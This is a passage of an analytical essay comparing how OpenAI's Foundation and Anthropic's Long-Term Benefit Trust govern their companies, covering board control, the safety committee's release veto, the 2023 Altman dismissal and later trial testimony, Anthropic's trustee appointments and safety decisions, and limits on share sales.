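In most decisions, OpenAI's directors balance profit, the mission and the interests of people affected, like the directors of any public benefit corporation. On safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The charter also protects directors and officers from liability for following this rule, so an investor who lost money because the board delayed a dangerous model would have almost no chance of winning in court. Anthropic's directors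 have no such rule, so they may always give profit some weight.

The rule protects a cautious board well but does much less to restrain a reckless one, because it limits only the reasons directors may act on. A board that wants to release a model early can argue that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals.

The rule's scope is also unclear. OpenAI has not publicly defined what counts as a safety or security issue. California's memorandum includes every action and decision that members of the Foundation's safety committee take in that role, which suggests that the committee can bring a subject under the rule by taking it up. Lobbying probably falls outside the rule, a limit that Not For Private Gain criticizes. Yet a company's lobbying against a safety law could matter more than its handling of any single model.

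The attorneys general also made the company adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that is separate from its legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. This would be extraordinary for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the promise is not in the legal charter, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

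### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over OpenAI's models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's risk limits. It does not need the company board's agreement. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays.

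California's memorandum also requires the company and the Foundation to sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public. Outsiders therefore know that the committee can stop a launch, but not whether, for example, the company needs its approval to test an unreleased model internally.

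The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In a review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but still had no chief executive of its own.

If the committee is short of expert help, the Foundation has the right to get it from the company. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, research and access to models the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Any shortage is therefore most likely because the Foundation's directors have not insisted on more help.

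### Who owns OpenAI

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. OpenAI did not list Altman separately, so any shares he had would have been part of that 47%. Whether or not he owns shares, he needs the directors' support to keep his position.

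The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million, and its tax filing shows about $167 billion at the end of that year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the filing, says this made the Foundation the largest US charity by estimated assets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares.

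By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. That would be about 23% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation reported in June, while a full 26% would be worth $222 billion. The comparison is rough because the $200 billion is a round number. But the Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages should both fall whenever OpenAI sells new shares to others. The Foundation's right to appoint directors stays the same.

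The rights to more shares are presumably the warrant that the Foundation received in the recapitalisation. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the payment grows as the price rises further. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when the public needs caution, and could bias the safety committee's decisions about releases.

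The ordinary shares create a similar incentive. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so it would lose $2.6 billion if a delay cost shareholders $10 billion. By comparison, it gave away about $41 million in 2025. Its directors don't get the money, but they decide which causes receive it, and Fried and Reiter think this makes them somewhat less willing to sacrifice profit. Anthropic's trustees don't have this incentive. However, a guardian that owns a quarter of the company also has good reason not to destroy it over a symbolic dispute, which was the danger at Ben & Jerry's.

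### What investors can do

Investors cannot appoint any of OpenAI's directors, but they can remove some. As Fried and Reiter read the company's charter, holders of two thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any 12-month period. That limit is a third of all seats, including vacant ones.

The company's board had seven directors at the recapitalisation, so investors could have removed two of them in a year. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, in July 2026. If nobody has left since the recapitalisation, the board has nine directors and investors can remove three in a year. With eight directors, the limit would still be two.

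Investors could keep removing directors for decades without ever choosing one, because the Foundation fills the vacant seats. If they removed three directors on the first day they could and three more a year later, they would have unseated six of the nine, but the Foundation would have filled the first three seats straight away and would fill the next three too.

They would also struggle to get the votes. At the October 2025 stakes, holders other than the Foundation had 74% of the shares, and removing a director would have taken two thirds of those, or about 49% of the company. Microsoft's 27% was more than a third of the outside votes, so the other outside holders could not have removed a director without its agreement. Microsoft would lose this blocking power once new shares sold to others made up about 6.5% of the enlarged company, which may already have happened.

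*Not For Private Gain* describes the rule differently, as a vote by two thirds of all the company's shareholders, and notes that the Foundation's shares make removal harder. Under that version, investors would have needed about 90% of the outside votes in October 2025. A stock market listing would make either version harder to use, because many small shareholders never vote. If holders of a fifth of the outside shares did not vote, even the easier version would require 83% of the outside votes cast.

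Fried and Reiter conclude that investors' right to remove directors has "little bite". That seems correct if investors want control, but they might use the right only to influence whom the Foundation appoints. They could remove the three directors who seem most willing to give up profit, then do the same a year later. The Foundation might tire of the dispute and start appointing people they would accept. Not For Private Gain argues that any such power weakens the Foundation's control. Investors could also remove Altman from the board, though he would still be chief executive. They can't remove Kolter, because he isn't on the company's board.

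### The same people on two boards

Dismissing Altman would require the votes of a majority of the company's board. If the directors refused, the Foundation could replace them. This would be a strong safeguard if different people ran the Foundation and the company.

Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only Foundation directors known not to sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano has also joined the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he can judge technical claims for himself. But he is a senior adviser at the federal body that evaluates AI models, and in that job he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

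If the company's nine directors unanimously approved a launch that conflicted with the mission, the Foundation would have to decide whether to replace them, and they would hold nine of its eleven votes.

The Foundation's two extra directors, Kolter and Christiano, matter more when the company's board is divided. Dismissing Altman takes five of that board's nine votes, so he survives if four of the other eight directors support him. The Foundation's board can act with six of its eleven votes, assuming that it decides by simple majority. If Kolter and Christiano joined the four directors who opposed Altman, the six could replace his supporters on the company's board and then dismiss him. Altman therefore needs a fifth supporter to be safe from the Foundation.

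The Foundation's directors elect and remove one another, so the nine who also sit on the company's board could replace Kolter and Christiano. The attorneys general require the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, but they don't require the chair to be willing to oppose it.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because a director who attends the company's meetings learns about problems early, while one who sits only on the Foundation's board might not know what to ask. But Kolter attends every meeting of the company's board as an observer and receives everything its directors receive, which suggests that OpenAI could get the same benefit with less overlap.

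The duty to consider only the mission on safety and security also reduces the conflict between the two roles, because it applies on both boards. The conflict remains for most other decisions, such as whether to accept an offer for part of the business, where the same person must balance investors' interests on one board and serve only the mission on the other. The attorneys general require these directors to take yearly training on keeping the duties apart, and one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer.

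Altman is the only director who works for the company. California's memorandum requires most of the board to be independent, but the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence. For example, Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers, large enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's board members as people who "largely defer to Altman", though outsiders can't easily check this.

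California and Delaware both set a one-year deadline for reducing the overlap, but worded their conditions slightly differently. Delaware wanted at least two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment meets that condition. California asked for at least one "current" Foundation director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the directors from that time should have left the company's board by late October 2026. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Bonta may well accept Christiano as a substitute, but adding a new director leaves all the overlapping directors on both boards.

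### What the attorneys general can do

Two attorneys general oversee whether the OpenAI Foundation's directors serve its mission. They can intervene if the Foundation's directors appoint company directors who work against the mission, or fail to remove them, or if the safety committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. No public official checks whether Anthropic's trustees serve that company's purpose.

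California's agreement requires members of a Foundation committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company executives to be available every quarter. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, which Delaware law alone would not require.

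The notice requirement doesn't give the attorneys general a veto. If the Foundation's directors agreed to give up control, the attorneys general would have three weeks to examine the plan and decide whether to go to court. The period doesn't start until they have all the material facts, so OpenAI can't shorten it by sending an incomplete notice.

Fried and Reiter doubt that regulators can supervise guardians well. They cite Tallarita's argument that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. OpenAI's restructuring is evidence against this, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year on it and made one of the world's most valuable companies abandon its plan.

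The attorneys general were in an unusually strong position then, however, because they could block something OpenAI wanted to do, and delay hurt OpenAI. Now OpenAI can carry on as it is, and an attorney general who thinks it has neglected safety must find the evidence, start a case and persuade a judge. The agreement makes the Foundation pay for outside experts, but only to review the major changes that require 21 days' notice. The state has to pay for its own experts to assess whether the committee should have stopped a particular model.

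California also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. The memorandum's opening paragraphs mention the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides in the state and the tax revenue it contributes, and the first condition is that both headquarters stay there. This gives Bonta's office a reason to avoid a fight that might drive the company away, though he could still act on a serious danger. Delaware has fewer jobs at stake, and Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

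If neither office acts, hardly anyone else can. Shareholders would probably lose a suit against the company's directors, and Fried and Reiter note that it is unclear who else could sue the Foundation.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The Trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote for the other three |
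| Who the guardians are | Eleven Foundation directors, nine of them also company directors | Up to five trustees, who appoint other people to the board |
| Guardian's financial stake | Roughly a quarter of the shares, and a warrant | None |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, profit and people affected |
| Guardian's direct power over models | A committee can halt any release | The Trust must approve one kind of risk assessment |
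| What investors can do | Remove up to a third of the board a year, without choosing replacements | Change or end the Trust with a large enough majority |
| Public officials who can enforce the mission | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None with a comparable role |

The OpenAI Foundation's directors have more legal power than Anthropic's trustees in almost every row of the table, but they are much less independent of the people they oversee. If Anthropic's trustees want to act against the chief executive, the founders, employees or investors may be able to obstruct them. Nobody outside the OpenAI Foundation could legally stop its directors from dismissing Altman, but the directors would first have to decide that a company they help to run had gone wrong.

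OpenAI's planned listing does not have to change any of this. The company can sell ordinary shares to the public while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and the buyers would get little say beyond taking part in the limited removal right. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's appointment power and the safety committee's contract will both survive a listing. The appointment power is safer, because the Foundation would have to agree to any reduction and warn California first. For the committee's contract, the company only has to send California material amendments "promptly", so the state could learn of a change after it had taken effect.

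## How the two boards have used their power

OpenAI's directors have dismissed their chief executive once, in November 2023. Sam Altman was back in the job within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board. Anthropic's trustees have never publicly opposed their company's leaders. Their record consists of the directors they have appointed and a few safety decisions in which they may have had a part.

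### Five days in November 2023

Six people then sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Three other directors had resigned earlier that year, so four votes made a majority. The bylaws let a majority remove a director without notice or a formal meeting.

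Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo used their four votes to dismiss Altman on Friday 17 November. According to Fried and Reiter, who reconstructed the week from press reports, they told him on a video call at noon that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman, who was not on the call, resigned in protest. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand. It said publicly that it looked forward to working with Murati.

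Microsoft, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors privately pressed the directors to bring Altman back, while OpenAI's senior managers negotiated for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

The directors held out through the weekend. On Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. They also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever later confirmed in court (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026), but the merger did not happen. Microsoft then announced that Altman and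 Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

By Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal. Sutskever said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his role (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

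The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Altman did not regain his board seat at first, and he agreed to an inquiry by outside lawyers. In March 2024 the lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached that conclusion.

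### The share sale that was about to close

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell some of their shares. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, by Clark, Holmes and Victor, reports that Thrive was leading a group of buyers in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and was due to close as early as the next month. The Loadstar quotes The Information as reporting that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell either no longer expected the deal to happen or expected a lower price.

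The sale of employees' shares resumed after Altman returned. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reports that the buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, and possibly more. If $1 billion had gone entirely to the 770 employees, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower, since former employees and investors could sell too, but many people still had a great deal of money at stake in what the board did that week. Thrive was both the main buyer of the employees' shares and one of the investors campaigning for Altman's return.

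The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. OpenAI had been valued at $29 billion a year earlier, so employees' shares had nearly tripled in value, and most employees had a rare chance to sell them.

### What the former directors said under oath

In November 2023 the board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. A fuller account came in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018 and now owns a competing AI developer, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed and $150 billion in damages paid to the nonprofit.

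Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document of evidence accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He told the court that this conduct did not help with any grand goal, including creating safe AI.

In a video deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events". She had joined the board thinking the nonprofit structure could withstand investor pressure, but it depended on the leadership keeping directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. In video testimony described by Fortune (2026), Toner said the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", and that their move against Altman began partly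 when Sutskever came to her with his concerns.

Murati, who had been chief technology officer under Altman, said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He blamed misunderstandings and criticised how the board had handled his removal.

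Each of these witnesses had something at stake. Sutskever and Murati now run companies that compete with OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the dispute. But Sutskever also still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, so discrediting its chief executive could have cost him a lot of money. He had also written his document before the dismissal, when he had no failed decision to justify. Four people with different positions in the company made much the same complaint, which is fairly good evidence that the directors honestly distrusted Altman but weaker evidence that he meant to deceive them.

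Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom they paid $1,500 an hour. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer supports the directors' right to dismiss a chief executive for a lack of candour, but it was not his role to establish whether Altman had done these things.

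On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Associated Press, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had misled his board, and the verdict doesn't clear him of what the former directors said about him.

### How staff with shares can defeat a board

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of why companies with a social purpose tend to lose it. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a premium for their shares and plans to drop a costly commitment, such as clean production. A shareholder who cares about the commitment would feel a loss if their own decision ended it, but will sell if the premium is greater than that loss multiplied by the chance that their decision settles the matter. At a company with millions of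 shareholders, that chance is almost zero, so even people who care a lot will sell. Boards can see this coming, and they drop the commitment themselves to keep bidders away.

OpenAI and Anthropic both closed this route by taking the decisive votes away from investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they defended against the wrong people. A company that can't yet afford high salaries pays its engineers, and sometimes its suppliers, partly in shares. These "superstakeholders" want the same profits as shareholders, and they can also stop the company from working. An ordinary investor who is angry with the board can only sell, but an engineer can leave with knowledge the company needs, and Microsoft could have shut off OpenAI's computers. Altman once said that this would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed."

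Shares also change how much risk employees want their company to take. An employee who lives on a salary has good reason to prefer a stable company, because the salary rises little if a gamble succeeds and stops if the company fails. Owning a large block of shares means gaining much more from a success. OpenAI's employees also had less reason than usual to fear the company failing, because a skilled AI developer could easily find another job.

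The threat to leave also worked somewhat like a bank run. The more people left, the less the shares of those who stayed would be worth, so an employee who expected an exodus had reason to join it. Microsoft's offer meant that nobody risked being out of work, and because the letter was conditional, most signers expected never to have to leave. Refusing to sign, however, might have meant being one of the few people who sided with the board.

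The directors had nothing comparable to offer. They could appoint a chief executive but could not make anyone work for that person. Fried and Reiter note that one of the directors was willing to see the company destroyed, but this was a weak threat because Microsoft was ready to rebuild much of OpenAI in-house. If the board had refused to yield, Altman would probably have continued developing the technology anyway, with no nonprofit in control.

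The argument is weakest on why employees signed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* admits that it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI. Employees may have signed because they admired Altman, because the board wouldn't explain itself, or because their colleagues and managers had signed. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". A researcher could test how much the money mattered by checking whether employees with large holdings signed more readily than new recruits with few shares. Nobody has published such a comparison, and because about nine in ten employees signed, there would be little variation to explain.

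Employees have more money at stake now than they did then. Josh Achiam of OpenAI acknowledged during cross-examination that his shares were worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). With that much to lose, even an employee who isn't greedy can find reasons to think the board is wrong.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers ways to weaken this pressure. A company could tie the number of shares it gives staff to whether it meets safety goals over, say, three years. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that has already drifted from the mission might set easy goals, so an outside body such as Anthropic's Trust would have to judge the company's performance. The dangers may also take much longer than three years to appear, and few engineers would wait ten years for their pay. A company could instead pay staff in cash and raise money through bonds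 that it doesn't have to repay if it keeps to its mission, but few investors want to buy such bonds.

Start-ups pay in shares because they are short of cash, but that reason is less convincing at Anthropic since its listing. The remaining obstacle to paying only in cash is that engineers can go to a competitor that offers shares.

### Which reading the facts support

Supporters of controlled ownership can point out that Microsoft and Thrive had no votes on the nonprofit's board and still pushed it to reverse a decision about its chief executive. If investors can do that without votes, giving them votes would hardly help the mission. On this view, the structure was right but too weak, and the directors needed more support inside the company and perhaps computing power that didn't depend on Microsoft.

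Critics who worry about entrenchment draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In their view, the board had every right to dismiss the chief executive but could not, and he ended the week with a board more to his liking. The loyalty of his staff and the interests of his investors protected him, rather than any voting rule.

Fried and Reiter blame OpenAI's directors for doing too much. By their account, the board nearly wiped out investors for the sake of safety, and the company then lost some of its most safety-minded researchers, including Murati and Sutskever. They doubt this would have happened under directors who answered to people with money at risk. They acknowledge that the directors may have had motives other than safety.

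The testimony, most of which came out shortly after Fried and Reiter finished their paper, makes those other motives look more important. The directors' main complaint was that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. Any board, including one elected by investors, might dismiss a chief executive for that. So the episode is poor evidence that mission guardians will sacrifice a company to an ideal, even though one director was apparently prepared to. Fried and Reiter's view of the result is better supported. The directors wanted tighter oversight of Altman, and they lost their seats while he kept his job.

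Much of that failure seems to have come from poor preparation. Sutskever had been thinking for a year about dismissing Altman, yet the directors acted without a successor who would stay on their side, a public explanation that staff could accept, or any understanding with Microsoft. A better-prepared board might have succeeded. But preparation would have been hard, because Altman could have found out if the directors had consulted Microsoft or senior managers.

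Overall, the facts favour the critics on the question of removal, because full legal control was not enough to keep out a popular chief executive when nearly all the staff wanted him back. The facts don't support the critics' further claim that investors should have had the votes, since the investors who spoke up wanted Altman to stay. An investor-elected board would have been less likely to act on the former directors' complaints, whether or not they were right.

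Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new board's members also lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. By her account, OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of very capable AI, and another that worked on keeping such AI under human control. She then left. The new directors had the same legal duty to the mission as their predecessors, but they knew those predecessors had been replaced after confronting Altman.

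### How Anthropic's Trust has filled its seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after what Anthropic described as a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl, of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah; Zach Robinson, of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the group as largely aligned with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI catastrophes.

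Two of the Trust's five founding trustees had left by early 2025, and the others had not replaced them. By late October 2026 only Shah remained of the founders, and one of the five seats was empty. Those who left included the only founding trustee who had spent his career on technical AI safety. He now serves on an OpenAI committee that can halt a model's release, which no Anthropic trustee can do directly.

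These changes don't show that anyone pushed the trustees out. They served one-year terms and had demanding jobs elsewhere, and a trustee whose main employer advises governments on AI could easily have conflicts of interest. But three years is a short time for a body meant to focus on the long term, and new trustees have to learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

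The Trust was also slow to use its main power. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. Under the May 2024 charter, they would get the right to fill three of five seats in May 2027 or eight months after the company had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. Anthropic seems to have passed that total by the middle of 2024, so the trustees should have had the right to elect a majority by about the end of February 2025.

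By then the trustees had chosen one director, the software executive Jay Kreps, appointed in May 2024. They added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, which still left them one short of three. By the spring of 2026 they had chosen four of the seven directors, but they lost their majority when Kreps resigned. In both periods when they lacked a majority, the trustees had a right to one that they weren't using.

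Good directors are hard to find, but the trustees could have kept their majority by appointing someone they trusted for a few months while they went on looking. They apparently saw no need to, which suggests that they weren't expecting a fight with management.

### Anthropic's safety decisions in 2026

The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on the limited release of Mythos, a powerful model that the company held back from general use in 2026. This is the closest thing to public evidence that they have influenced a product. But the company doesn't have to follow their advice, and outsiders don't know what the executives would have done without it. The trustees may have argued for the limits or simply agreed with them.

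In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing more capable models, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind. A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only hand its lead to a less careful competitor. An equally serious objection is that a promise to stop matters most when competitors haven't stopped, because that is when it is hard to keep.

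Anthropic had created the Trust for decisions like this one. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the commitments, had for some time required the board to consult the trustees before approving changes. The trustees should therefore have had the chance to object, and they had chosen at least two of the directors. No objection became public. The trustees may have found the argument for the change convincing, won concessions in the wording, or disagreed and given way. If they agreed, critics who expected the Trust to hold Anthropic to its original promises had misunderstood it. The Trust's duty is to see that the company balances its goals responsibly, and trustees can decide that breaking an old promise is responsible.

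The decision came up again on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

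The statement's long list of signatures shows that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that its governance has failed. The specific accusation is more useful because the plan in Anthropic's S-1 does depend on self-improving AI. The company offers to let outside evaluators work inside it but, as Mowshowitz reads the document, won't otherwise slow down unilaterally. The trustees are not known to have joined the dispute, either by replying or by criticizing the plan, but the statement indirectly concerns them because they choose most of the directors who oversee that plan.

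Twelve days later Anthropic slowed down somewhat on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that the company would use the time for security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

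Eleven days after Anthropic became a listed company, its leaders held back products without having to fear that shareholders would replace them. At an ordinary company, an activist investor might have started a campaign the next day. Defenders of controlled ownership can fairly use this as evidence.

How much Anthropic gave up is less clear. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The time might still be valuable if Anthropic used it to fix its security, which could matter more than when a capability arrives.

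Amodei, the chief executive, announced the delay, and nobody outside the company knows whether the trustees asked for it, approved it or heard about it afterwards. The delay is therefore better evidence that he is willing to hold back than that anyone could make him. If he changed his mind in January, the announcement alone would not let the trustees enforce the delay.

### What the Trust's silence can mean

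There is no public case of the Trust opposing Anthropic's management. Critics take this as a sign that the Trust is weak, but influential trustees would also have good reasons to keep quiet. They can press directors in private, and a public quarrel could frighten customers and drive engineers to competitors. In 2023, OpenAI's staff quickly turned against the directors who had started one. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors argued with Unilever in private for about two decades, so outsiders could have thought the board was passive.

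Weak trustees would stay silent for other reasons. They might not learn of a problem in time, might doubt that their directors would support them, or might prefer a pleasant, prestigious position to a fight. Those who can sue them also have little reason to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees, but that shareholders would be unlikely to sue them for allowing something unsafe but profitable.

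The trustees' three years of public silence are only weak evidence that they lack influence. As a rough illustration, suppose that influential trustees had a 90% chance of staying silent for that long and weak ones had a 99% chance. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance that the trustees are influential at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. The silence would be much stronger evidence if influential trustees were likely to speak out, but Anthropic designed the Trust to work through directors, not public statements.

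The slow appointments are better evidence, because the trustees control them and outsiders can see them. They modestly support the view that the Trust is weak, or at least that it has been content to let management lead. The changes to the scaling policy could provide a better test if the trustees published their view each time the company consulted them, even in a sentence or two. Outsiders would then learn whether the trustees had ever disagreed and whether the board had listened.

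## Whether limits on selling shares guard the mission or the managers

Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, its employees and investors needed the board's approval to sell shares. OpenAI's shareholders still need the company's consent. Such limits can keep shares away from people who would use them to damage the mission. But Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation already choose most or all of the directors, so a hostile buyer could not easily have taken over either board. The limits have had more effect on who could own shares and when employees could sell them.

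### How a company stops a sale

A company usually puts a transfer limit in its bylaws or in a contract that shareholders sign. Delaware law lets the company require consent for any sale. But if the company adopts the limit after issuing the shares, the limit binds only holders who agreed to it or voted for it.

Suppose an employee finds someone willing to pay $1 million for some of her shares. Under a typical agreement, she must first tell the company who the buyer is and what they will pay. The company then has a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares itself on the same terms. NVCA's *Model ROFRA* (2026), a standard contract from the American venture capital industry's trade association, lets the company buy some or all of the shares after notifying the seller and the investors. Buying them all keeps the outsider out, but the company has to find the $1 million. A consent rule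 costs the company less because the board can block the sale without buying the shares.

If an employee sells shares without permission, the company ignores the sale. Anthropic (2026) warned in a notice first published in February that any transfer its board had not approved was void and would not appear in its records. The buyer gets no vote and no claim on profits, and has to pursue the seller for a refund.

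Both companies also restrict indirect ownership. A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company or fund that holds a single investment and sells stakes in itself, so one name on the cap table can represent hundreds of people. In a forward contract, the seller keeps the shares and promises to hand over the shares or their value later. Anthropic banned SPVs from holding its stock and told readers to assume that any offer of indirect access was invalid. OpenAI's notice of July 2025 was slightly milder, conceding that some offers of exposure to its shares are unproblematic (OpenAI, 2025). But it warned that an unauthorised deal might invalidate the underlying shares, so an employee who sold a forward contract could lose the shares.

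These rules are hard to enforce, because a company sees only the names in its own records. One SPV can sell a stake to another, which sells stakes to the public, and the company may never find out. In May 2026 Anthropic named eight trading platforms as unauthorised. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) described this as a crackdown, "at least rhetorically". Two of the platforms objected. According to Quartz (2026), Forge said it never moved private shares without the company's approval, and Hiive said much the same. Anthropic had also suggested that anyone offering its shares to the general public was probably either committing fraud or selling something that might be worthless. By October it had dropped the mention of fraud, kept the warning that the investment might be worthless, and was naming only one firm, Unicorns Exchange.

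### Why a company might want to choose its shareholders

The mission argument for transfer limits has four steps:

1. Shares can bring votes, information and access to management.
2. Some owners would use these against the mission. A competitor may want technical secrets, a foreign government may want the technology itself, and a fund that plans to sell within a year may want a quick launch.
3. Small holdings can look harmless until one buyer gathers enough of them to matter.
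4. In an open market the company often learns who the buyer is afterwards, while a consent rule lets it refuse beforehand.

The argument is sound for an ordinary start-up whose shareholders elect the board. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the third step is much weaker.

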